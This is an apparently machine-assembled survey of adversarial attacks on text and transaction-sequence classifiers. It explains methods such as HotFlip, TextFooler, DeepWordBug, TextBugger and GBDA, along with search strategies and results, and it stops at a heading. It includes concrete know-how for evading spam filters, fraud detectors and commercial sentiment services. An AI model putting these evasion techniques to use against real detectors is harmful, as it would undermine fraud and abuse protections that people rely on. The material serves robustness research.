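# Adversarial attacks on text and categorical sequences: changing characters, words, sentences and transaction records

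## What an adversarial example is when the input is text or codes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually only a little, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer while the correct answer stays the same. Much of the early work on deep networks used images, but models that take in text or sequences of codes, such as a client's card purchases or a patient's treatments, have the same weakness.

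Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One item reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The model assigned it to World with a score of 57%. When the researchers changed "mood" to "mooP", the model assigned the item to Science/Technology with a score of 95%, although anyone reading it would still call it world news with a typo.

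### Scores, loss and tokens

The model in this example is a classifier, a program that picks one of a fixed set of classes for each input. It first computes a score for every class, and the scores add up to 100%. The Soweto item shows that a score of 95% does not guarantee that the class is correct, although people often treat these scores as probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct class. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's score. A score of 57% for World gives a loss of about 0.56. After the change, Sci/Tech scores 95%, so World scores at most 5% and the loss is at least 3.0. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, to make the loss small over many labelled examples. An attacker instead changes the input to make the loss large, leaving the parameters fixed.

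That separates adversarial examples from poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with a model's training, for instance by planting bad examples in the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs of a model that is already in use. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. The person who typed "mooP" needed no access to the training data.

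Software splits a text classifier's input into tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words or whole words, depending on the model. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used a dictionary of 10,000 common words, plus one catch-all entry for every other word, and gave each entry an embedding of 128 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

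Attackers also use masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens around them. Given "this was a ___ movie", the model ranks every word in its vocabulary by how well it fits the gap. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can use the top-ranked words as candidate replacements. These words tend to suit the context but may change the meaning, since "great" and "terrible" both fit the gap.

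### Why the methods for images do not carry over

When the input is an image *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the class that the model predicts, the attacker wants the smallest change *z* such that *f*(*x* + *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The gradient of the loss helps to find it, because it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply. One standard technique, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Each pixel changes too little for a person to notice, but the effects on the loss add up.

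A small *z* can be added to a pixel's brightness but not to a word, because a word is not a number. It can be added to a word's embedding, which is a list of numbers, but almost every point in a 128-dimensional embedding space corresponds to no word. In the dictionary of Papernot and colleagues, only 10,001 points do. A small step away from the embedding of "good" therefore lands on a point that can't be written as text. Ebrahimi and colleagues criticize earlier work that added noise to word embeddings because it produced no actual text.

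The attacker can round to the nearest real word, but the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point, and the nearest word may be some distance away. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) warn in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* that converting from continuous space back to tokens can produce a sequence far from the original, which makes the gradient useless. Even a word that is close by may not have a similar meaning. Roth and colleagues point out that a word's neighbours often include its opposite, as with "fast" and "slow", because opposites appear in the same contexts.

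Trying every possibility is a poor alternative. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are about 710,000 ways to replace one word in a 71-word review and roughly 250 billion ways to replace two.

Papernot and colleagues found a workable compromise in an algorithm that changes one word at a time. It picks a word in the review and works out whether increasing or decreasing each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding would lower the score of the current class. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the original in the directions that best match those changes, and repeats the process with other words until the predicted class changes. On 2,000 movie reviews averaging 71 words, about nine replacements per review were enough to make every prediction wrong. The model had trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly before the attack;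 its accuracy on new reviews was only 78%.

In the negative review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the algorithm replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the model changed its answer to positive. The altered review is still negative, but it is no longer grammatical. A year later, HotFlip instead used the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible swap of one real character for another.

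### Levels of change

Researchers usually sort attacks on text by the size of the unit that changes. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) illustrates two of the usual levels with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A character-level attack might split "cat" into "c at", while a sentence-level attack rephrases the whole sentence as "The mat was where the cat sat". The word level lies between these, and an attacker there might replace "cat" with "feline".

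*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that small changes to characters can do disproportionate damage because they change how the text is split into tokens. A model with a token for "excellent" may split "excellemt" into several unrelated fragments. Some character changes are invisible to readers. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, includes letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones, and characters that do not show on the screen.

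Word-level changes are more of a problem for the definition because they can change the correct answer. Shaw and colleagues give an example of a word-level attack that turns "The product is excellent" into "The product is terrible". A sentiment classifier is right to change its answer here. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point about replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", where they expect the model to predict a different label. The formula for images has no term for the correct answer and rarely needs one, since a change too faint to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. With text, someone has to check separately that the correct answer has stayed the same.

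Whether a change passes the check depends on the task. *Modeling the Attack* includes replacing words with their antonyms among its word-level changes. This would make no sense for a classifier of opinions, because the swap can reverse the opinion. But a detector of AI-written text classifies text by its origin, and a machine-written review is still mostly machine-written after someone swaps "good" for "bad".

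### Measuring the change and the damage

The size of a change is usually measured by the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. The distance from "Hello" to "Helo" is 1, because deleting one "l" is enough. The distance from "Hello" to "Haloo" is 2, because "e" is replaced with "a" and the second "l" with "o". The distance from "Helo" to "Haloo" is also 2, because "e" is replaced with "a" and an "o" is inserted.

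Word error rate (WER) is edit distance counted in whole tokens instead of characters, so the two measures can differ. Changing all four letters of "mood" gives a character edit distance of 4 but a WER of 1. Splitting "cat" into "c at" inserts one character, a space, but gives a WER of 2 because one word has become two different ones. Despite its name, WER is often a plain count. The normalised version divides that count by the length of the longer sequence.

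Neither measure tracks meaning. "The product is terrible" has a WER of 1 from "The product is excellent", while "The mat was where the cat sat" has a WER of 5 from "The cat sat on the mat", which means the same thing. Edit distance is therefore close to useless for judging whether a paraphrase attack has changed the text too much.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. The news classifier in *HotFlip* had a clean accuracy of 91.7%, and the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases. Out of every 100 news items, the model classifies about 92 correctly. If the 98.2% counts only correctly classified items, the attack makes the model misclassify about 90 of those 92.

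An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how much of the text it could change. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attack change up to 10% of the characters. When success required the model to give the wrong class a score of at least 50%, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. The single letter changed in "mooP" is one of the smaller edits.

### Purchases and treatments as sequences

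The tokens in these definitions need not be words. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, attacked a classifier that predicts a bank client's gender from about three days of transactions, or roughly ten tokens on average. A typical token is 4814_1030_3. The first number is the merchant category code, which gives the kind of business, the second is the type of transaction, and the third is the size of the payment, from 0 for the smallest tenth of purchases to 9 for the largest. The researchers also used insurance records, in which each token is a code for what happened at a clinic visit and the classifier decides whether a patient's whole sequence is fraudulent. Of the 381,013 patients, 1.5% had fraudulent records.

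Edit distance works for transaction records as it does for text. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) observes that two neighbouring purchases may have no logical connection, so there is no grammar for a change to violate. There is also no agreed notion of similar meaning. A thesaurus lists "superb" under "excellent", but there is no equivalent reference for checking whether a payment at a drugstore is a fair substitute for one at a bookshop.

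In another respect, the attacker has less freedom than with text. A client who wants a better credit score cannot delete a transaction from the bank's history, and usually cannot insert one into the past. But the client can make a new purchase, which adds a token at the end. Two such purchases always give a WER of 2, but the normalised WER depends on the length of the history. It is 0.17 if they are added to ten transactions and less than 0.01 if they are added to 268, the average length in a credit-scoring data set from the 2021 paper.

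The correct answer for a record of purchases or claims can be easier or harder to determine than for text. A purchase doesn't change a client's gender, so any added purchase that flips the gender prediction produces an adversarial example. Fraud is different because it depends on the claims themselves. Removing the false claims from a record changes the correct answer along with the prediction, so the edited record isn't an adversarial example.

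### From spam filters to bank records

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got past filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game in which every change to a message has a drawback for the spammer, because a message altered too much no longer sells the product. It also identifies fraud detection as a field with the same problem.

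The filters of the time were mostly linear. Such a filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Adding enough words with negative weights will get almost any message through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes, using two filters trained on Hotmail messages. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed 30 added words to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker without feedback needed up to 150, chosen because they were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them.

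Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to this work on spam. They object to the common practice of dating it from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by fooling deep networks with imperceptible changes to images. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues applied the gradient methods to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. From 2017 attacks on text appeared in quick succession. Hosseini and colleagues changed the toxicity scores of Google's Perspective service by putting spaces or dots between letters, and Belinkov and Bisk disrupted translation systems with keyboard typos. By 2021 Roth and colleagues had more than twenty papers to classify. In two 2020 papers, Fursov and colleagues applied the methods to bank transactions and health records.

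Attacks on text have come to need fewer edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) presents Charmer, an attack that succeeds 97% to 100% of the time with an average of about 1.5 to 1.8 edits. Choosing good replacement words remains harder. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares attacks on movie reviews. An older method built on BERT replaced "powerful" with "short", although "emphatic" would have been much closer to the original.

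## Setting up a test: what the attacker knows, may change and how it searches

Many of the dozens of named attacks on text share most of their parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds 16 attacks in one software library and describes each as four choices: a goal, the changes the attacker may make, the constraints a changed text must satisfy, and a search method for choosing which changes to try.

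One of the 16 is TextFooler, whose goal is to cause any wrong prediction. It may replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps synonyms close together and opposites far apart. The constraints require the replacement to be the same part of speech and the whole text to stay similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings. To search, TextFooler ranks the words by how much they affect the model's prediction and replaces them in that order, starting with the most important. In one example, a BERT-based classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, but rated it 100% negative after TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless".

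Changing one part of an attack produces a different attack. DeepWordBug searches much as TextFooler does, but it edits characters instead of words and limits the edit distance. Half of the 16 attacks use this kind of search, so a newly named attack often differs from earlier ones in its list of replacements or its constraints.

The goal can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. For example, making a classifier mislabel a World news item is easier than making it label the item Sports. With only two classes, the goals are the same. The search also uses the goal to measure how close a failed attempt came, usually as 1 minus the score of the correct class.

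### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute gradients, which estimate the effect of every possible change at once. A company testing its own classifier has them, as does anyone attacking a model whose parameters are public. Outsiders often know much less. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

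Many attackers see only the model's scores for each class, for example through a cloud service that returns a confidence with every prediction. They can still tell whether a change helped. If the score for the correct class drops from 90% to 70%, the predicted label stays the same, but the attacker knows to keep the change.

An attacker who sees only labels loses this guidance. A spam filter that either delivers or blocks a message gives the same answer at 90% confidence as at 70%. Attackers commonly start with a text changed so heavily that the label is already wrong, then undo as many changes as possible while it stays wrong. This can take many queries, so *PivotAttack* (2026) and *LBA* (2026) present label-only attacks designed to use few queries. In tests on six language models and four data sets, LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks.

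Some attackers can't experiment on the target model, or can do so only a few times before someone notices. They can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and send those inputs to the target model, hoping it makes the same mistakes. NIST reports that researchers used a substitute model to get past Proofpoint's email protection. A bank client who never sees the bank's credit model would have to do something similar.

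Real attackers may not use any of these methods. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A classifier that withstands a sophisticated search may still fail against simpler changes that the search did not allow.

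### The size of the search

Suppose a text has 20 words and each word has 10 possible replacements. Each position then has 11 options, including the original word, so there are 11^20 possible texts, or about 7 × 10^20. At a million queries per second, testing them all would take about 21 million years.

Importance ranking makes the problem manageable. The attacker deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with a marker for an unknown word, and records how far the correct class's score falls. This takes 20 queries. Starting with the most important word, the attacker then tries its 10 replacements, keeps the best one and moves on to the next word. Even if every word has to change, the total is about 220 queries. But the ranking describes the original text, and a word's importance may change once its neighbours do.

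At each step, greedy search tries every replacement for every unchanged word and keeps the best one, so the order of changes is not fixed in advance. The first step takes 200 queries, the second takes 190, and changing all 20 words requires 2,100. Beam search works the same way but keeps several of the best texts at each step. With a beam width of 8, the maximum rises to about 15,000 queries, but the search can find successful combinations that begin with a change that looked second-best at first.

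Genetic search starts with a population of texts, each with a different change. The texts that fool the model most have the best chance of becoming parents. For each new text, the algorithm picks two parents, takes each word at random from one or the other, and then replaces one more word. The version in *TextAttack* uses 60 texts and runs for at most 20 generations.

Particle swarm optimisation also works with a population, but it records the best version of each text (a "particle") found so far. It then changes each text by swapping in words from that text's own best version and from the best version found in the whole swarm, with some random changes to keep the texts from all becoming alike.

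### A controlled comparison

The original papers make it hard to tell which search works best, because researchers often introduce a new search together with new constraints, and an attack may succeed more often simply because its constraints are looser. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that TextFooler was compared with an older genetic attack even though the two attacks filtered their candidates with different tools.

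Yoo and colleagues therefore tested the search methods with the same replacements and constraints. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on Yelp reviews, shorter movie reviews, and pairs of sentences. The table gives the results for BERT on the two sets of reviews, with replacements from WordNet, a database of synonyms. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

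| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Movie reviews: success | Movie reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Importance ranking (unknown-word marker) | 55.3% | 232 | 55.6% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

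Particle swarm clearly led on Yelp but needed about three times as many queries as beam search. Over all the experiments, it used 6.3 times as many (excluding one outlier), and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. Genetic search did worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and achieving a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short.

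The search methods that need less computation also change more of the text. In successful attacks on Yelp reviews under stricter limits on replacements, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, while importance ranking changed 6.5%.

But the choice of replacements and constraints made more difference than any change of search method in the table. Greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded 40% of the time with the strict set, 63% with WordNet and 93% with HowNet, a database that links words through shared units of meaning. The 93% success rate may therefore reflect how loosely the test defined an acceptable replacement more than how vulnerable the model is.

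*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at the strict set, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average word then has only 0.72 possible replacements, and nearly three quarters of words have none, so a clever search has few options to choose from. On movie reviews, greedy search succeeded 20.6% of the time. A method that picked words and replacements at random, and kept those that helped, succeeded 17.3% of the time with less than half the queries.

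Without the constraints, the random method succeeded 98.7% of the time with about 16 queries, while greedy search needed over 1,100 to reach 100%. However, the random method changed 37.5% of the words and greedy search only 9.2%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are a poor way to compare search methods, because the models are too easy to fool and the constraints are too strict.

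Ranking words by their influence takes one query per word, so a long text needs many queries. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) instead finds the most influential word by repeatedly halving the text. For a 200-word review, this takes about eight rounds of halving instead of 200 separate tests.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* presents a genetic attack called GAversary. In one experiment it cut a small convolutional network's accuracy from 77% to 6%, while BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, cut it to 28%. GAversary used about 92 queries, compared with 59 for BAE. It also changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE, which may explain some of the larger drop in accuracy.

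### What greedy search can guarantee

None of these methods is certain to find the best attack. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the best set of replacements, with a limit on how many words may change, is NP-hard in general. They showed that a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every case of subset sum quickly.

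The proof concerns the worst case, and greedy search does well under one condition. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest output for the target class that the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set *S*. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns: allowing the attacker to change one more word helps less when many other words are already available to change. In symbols, if every word in *X* is also in *Y*, and word *i* is in neither, then

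*f*(*X* + *i*) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* + *i*) − *f*(*Y*).

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. If the best five replacements would raise the output by 10, greedy search finds five that raise it by at least 6.3, which may still not be enough to change the label.

The condition fails when two changes work only in combination. For example, a model might react to the phrase "not bad" but to neither word alone. Adding either word first would then have no benefit, so greedy search might never find the phrase.

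Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two kinds of network under narrow conditions. The first is a convolutional network that processes the text in non-overlapping windows and has no negative weights in its last layer. For this network, the proof covers only replacements that increase the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. The networks in their experiments don't meet these conditions, because the recurrent one had 512 memory units and the convolutional one used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), which the theorem excludes.

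Yoo and colleagues suspect that diminishing returns hold approximately for transformers such as BERT. The modest gap between greedy and beam search in their results fits this idea, but it doesn't establish a 63% guarantee for BERT.

### HotFlip: estimating every swap at once

The searches above run the model on each replacement to measure its effect. HotFlip, the white-box attack that changed "mood" to "mooP", instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all possible swaps at once.

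It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. In a three-letter alphabet of a, b and c, the letter a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0), so changing a to b means adding (−1, 1, 0). For a whole text, the vector for one flip has a −1 and a 1 at the position that changes and zeros everywhere else.

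The gradient of the loss *J* has an entry for every character at every position. Multiplying the gradient by the flip vector leaves only two of these entries:

estimated change in *J* = (gradient entry for b) − (gradient entry for a).

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from the current text to the changed one. One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes all the gradient entries. The attacker can then score every flip by subtraction and choose the one with the highest score. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions by treating each as a series of flips that shift the word's remaining letters right or left.

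A toy model shows how the estimate works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the model represents each letter by a single number *u*, with d = 0, P = 1 and z = 3. For the last letter of "mood", let the loss be

*J* = 0.8 + *u* − 0.4*u*².

With the original letter d, the loss is 0.8, which corresponds to a score of 45% for the correct class, World. The slope at *u* = 0 is 1, so the gradient entries for d, P and z are 0, 1 and 3. The estimated increase in loss from changing d to P is therefore 1, but the loss actually rises by 0.6, to 1.4. This still pushes the score for World below 25%, so one of the other three classes must now lead.

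Changing d to z lowers the loss to 0.2 and raises the score for World to 82%, even though an estimated loss increase of 3 made it look like the better flip. The slope was correct at the starting point, but the curve bends downwards before it reaches z.

Roth and colleagues describe a simple remedy from later work, which is to shortlist candidates using the gradient and then run the model on each one. In the toy example, two extra forward passes would show that P is the better choice.

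Lei and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. They compared three ways of choosing replacement words for Yelp reviews, each allowed to change at most 20% of a review's words. Relying on the linear estimate alone succeeded 9.1% of the time, while a greedy search that checked the model's actual scores succeeded 45.0% of the time. Their own method used gradients only to pick five influential words at a time, then tested combinations of replacements on the model. It succeeded 55.9% of the time and took about a quarter as long as the greedy search. Part of this advantage may come from the dropout in the target model, which adds noise to its scores and can hide the effect of changing a single word.

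To make several flips, HotFlip uses beam search and computes new gradients after each flip. With beam width *b* and at most *r* flips, it needs O(*br*) forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every possible flip would take O(*brL*|*V*|) forward passes, where *L* is the length of the text and |*V*| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character news item, an alphabet of 70 characters, a beam width of 10 and 20 flips, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while trying every flip would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

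Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the news test described earlier, in which HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters on average, on the AG News collection with a beam width of 10. They allowed a change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, so "mood" could not become "moon". Even when the wrong class had to score at least 90%, the attack fooled the model on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required score was high, and an attacker who tried random character changes without gradients did much worse than HotFlip. Human readers still classified the changed items almost as well as the originals.

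The same calculation works for whole words, with one entry per word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network that classifies sentences from movie reviews. To preserve the meaning, they required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and to be the same part of speech. They did not allow changes to very common words such as "the", or swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two flips, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly.

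In one of these, a harsh review calls "enigma" a good name for a "deliberately obtuse" film. Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the prediction, although the review is still plainly negative. As in the tests by Berger and colleagues, strict constraints may have left the attack with few words to try, so the low total does not show that word-level models are robust.

### Searching over probabilities instead of texts

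HotFlip moves from one real text to another and uses the gradient to choose each step. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that uses gradient descent throughout the search. GBDA adjusts the probability of every possible token at every position, which gradient descent can do because probabilities, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. It draws actual texts only after adjusting the probabilities.

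GBDA stores a table of numbers with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. At the start, the original token has a value of 12 or 15 and all the others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

Drawing a token at random is a jump, so no gradient can pass through it. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each value in a row. Picking the token with the largest total would be exactly the same as drawing a token according to the probabilities. Instead of picking one, the method gives each token *j* a weight:

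weight of *j* = exp((θ*ⱼ* + *gⱼ*) / *T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

Here θ*ⱼ* is the value in the table, *gⱼ* is the noise, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. If "good" and "fine" are the only tokens considered, and their totals after adding the noise are 2.1 and 1.9, their weights are 55% and 45% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the token with the higher total gets almost all the weight, and the result approaches choosing that token alone.

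The model then receives a blend of the tokens' embeddings in these proportions. Because every step is smooth, the attacker can compute how each number in the table affects the loss and adjust them all by gradient descent. The quantity that GBDA minimises has three parts:

- an adversarial part, which is high until a wrong class leads the correct one by a chosen margin
- a fluency part, which is high when a language model finds the token sequence unlikely
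- a similarity part, which is high when the embeddings drift away from those of the original text

After 100 rounds of adjustment, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the table, stopping when one fools the model. This step is necessary because a blend of tokens may fool the model even when no single token from the blend does.

The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on 1,000 news items and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews. Guo and colleagues also tried it without access to BERT's gradients or scores. They adjusted the table on another model, GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts for each item and checked whether BERT mislabelled any. This reduced BERT's accuracy on news to 8.8%, using an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which needs the target model's scores, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries. Hiding the scores therefore did little to protect a model that makes the same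 mistakes as a public one.

Some of the texts that changed the models' predictions may not be adversarial examples, because the edits may also have changed the correct label. One test was to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the prediction went from contradiction to entailment. The edit reverses the claim, so the new prediction may well be right. In a news item about the growing number of personal computers, GBDA changed "computers" to "consumers", and the prediction went from Science to Business, which is arguably the right category. The similarity part of the loss discourages such changes but does not prevent them, and the last step checks only whether the prediction differs from the original label.

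When an attack works with tokens, the model may also read different tokens from the ones the attack chose. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer may split that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. Guo and colleagues measured their results after splitting the text again.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) adapts the Gumbel-softmax method to small spelling changes. It splits influential words into fragments, then searches for replacements, using extra loss terms that favour fragments of similar appearance and length.

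## Changing characters

A reader recognizes "natu4e" as "nature" with the R mistyped as the 4 above it on the keyboard. BERT's tokenizer has a token for "nature" but none for "natu4e", so it splits the misspelling by repeatedly taking the longest token in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. This produces four tokens: "nat", "u", "4" and "e". The model therefore doesn't use the embedding it learned for "nature" and instead processes the word as fragments that also appear in many other words.

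Models that read only whole words replace every word outside their dictionary with the same "unknown" token. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while these dictionaries often hold no more than 50,000 words. A random typo will therefore almost always produce an unknown word.

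### Ranking the words, then misspelling them

Gao and colleagues built DeepWordBug, an attack that exploits this weakness. It first ranks the words by importance, either with the unknown-word marker described earlier or by comparing parts of the text. In the review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", comparing the scores for "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my" shows what "favorite" adds to the words before it. Comparing the scores for "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant" shows what it adds to the word after it.

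DeepWordBug then makes one random typo in each of the top words until it reaches its edit limit. "Team" might become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". The kind of typo hardly matters against a word-level model, because nearly all misspelled words map to the same unknown token.

In one test, Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM that separates spam from legitimate email. Up to 30 edits per message cut its accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. Typos in randomly chosen words cut it only to 67.8%, so ranking the words accounts for much of the drop. Across eight data sets, the best method of scoring words removed an average of 68% of the word-level model's accuracy and 48% of the accuracy of a convolutional network that reads characters.

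For a word-level model, each edit can erase a whole word. Thirty edits can therefore affect 16% of the average email in this test, which is noticeable but leaves it readable. The average AG News item has only 41 words, so 30 typos could damage almost three quarters of it. That is hardly a small change, so the results on short texts deserve less weight.

### Choosing among several edits

DeepWordBug never checks whether a different typo would do more damage. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, added this check. Their attack makes five versions of an important word, runs the model on each, and keeps the version that lowers the correct class's score the most. For "foolish", the five could be:

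- "f oolish", with a space inserted
- "folish", with a letter deleted
- "fooilsh", with two neighbouring letters swapped
- "fo0lish", with a letter replaced by a similar-looking character (or by a neighbour on the keyboard)
- "silly", a different word with a similar meaning

The last of these is a word replacement, so TextBugger is not purely a character-level attack.

To save queries on a long text, TextBugger first classifies each sentence separately. It discards sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text and starts with the remaining sentence that the model classifies most confidently. Within that sentence, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one. It abandons the attack if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the changed and original texts falls below 0.8.

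Li and colleagues tested the attack on the 2018 versions of commercial sentiment services. On IMDB film reviews, it succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, while DeepWordBug succeeded 68.1% and 56.3% of the time. It also changed far fewer words. On Amazon's service, it changed 1.2% of them, compared with 10% for DeepWordBug. The attack was less successful against Google's service, where it worked 70.1% of the time.

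One review complains of a "terrible" film with a "really weak" script. Amazon's service rated the review 100% negative. After TextBugger split "weak" into "wea k" and replaced characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" with look-alikes, the rating became 89% positive. In another review, the edits that flipped the prediction included changing "no" to "No". Li and colleagues suspect this helped because the two forms have different embeddings.

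### Trying every typo

The attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tries every permitted edit in the text, without a ranking, until one flips the prediction. It can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. If no single edit works, it keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence the most and tries all the edits again on the remaining words.

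The attack keeps the first and last letters of each word, because people can usually read a jumbled word when those letters are in place. It also skips very common words and words of fewer than four letters. Even with these limits, the predicted sentiment of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" changed from positive to negative when "beautiful" became "beuatiful", and also when "downbeat" became "dwnbeat".

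The table shows how accurately four sentiment models classified movie reviews under this attack. Guessing at random would give about 50%.

| What the model reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Pieces of words (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Models that read characters or pieces of words lost the most accuracy, even though a damaged word still gives them some usable information. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of options open to the attacker. An attacker can do little more to a word-level model than choose which word to blank out, whereas every misspelling can produce a different set of tokens for BERT, and the attacker can pick the most harmful.

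Counting the possible edits supports this explanation. With the first and last letters fixed, there are 7 ways to drop a letter from "beautiful" and 6 ways to swap two neighbours, but up to 208 ways to add a letter (26 letters in each of 8 gaps). Adding letters was also the most damaging single edit, bringing BERT down to 46.2%, while swaps brought it down to 64.1%.

In DeepWordBug, by contrast, the word-level model lost more accuracy than the character-level one. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because DeepWordBug picks typos at random and so doesn't benefit from the extra options, while each of its 30 edits makes the word-level model lose an entire word.

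Pruthi and colleagues also had people read 50 of the reviews that fooled the model. The readers identified the correct sentiment in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged reviews. The sample is small, but it suggests that one or two typos in the middle of words rarely change the correct answer.

### Charmer: ranking positions instead of words

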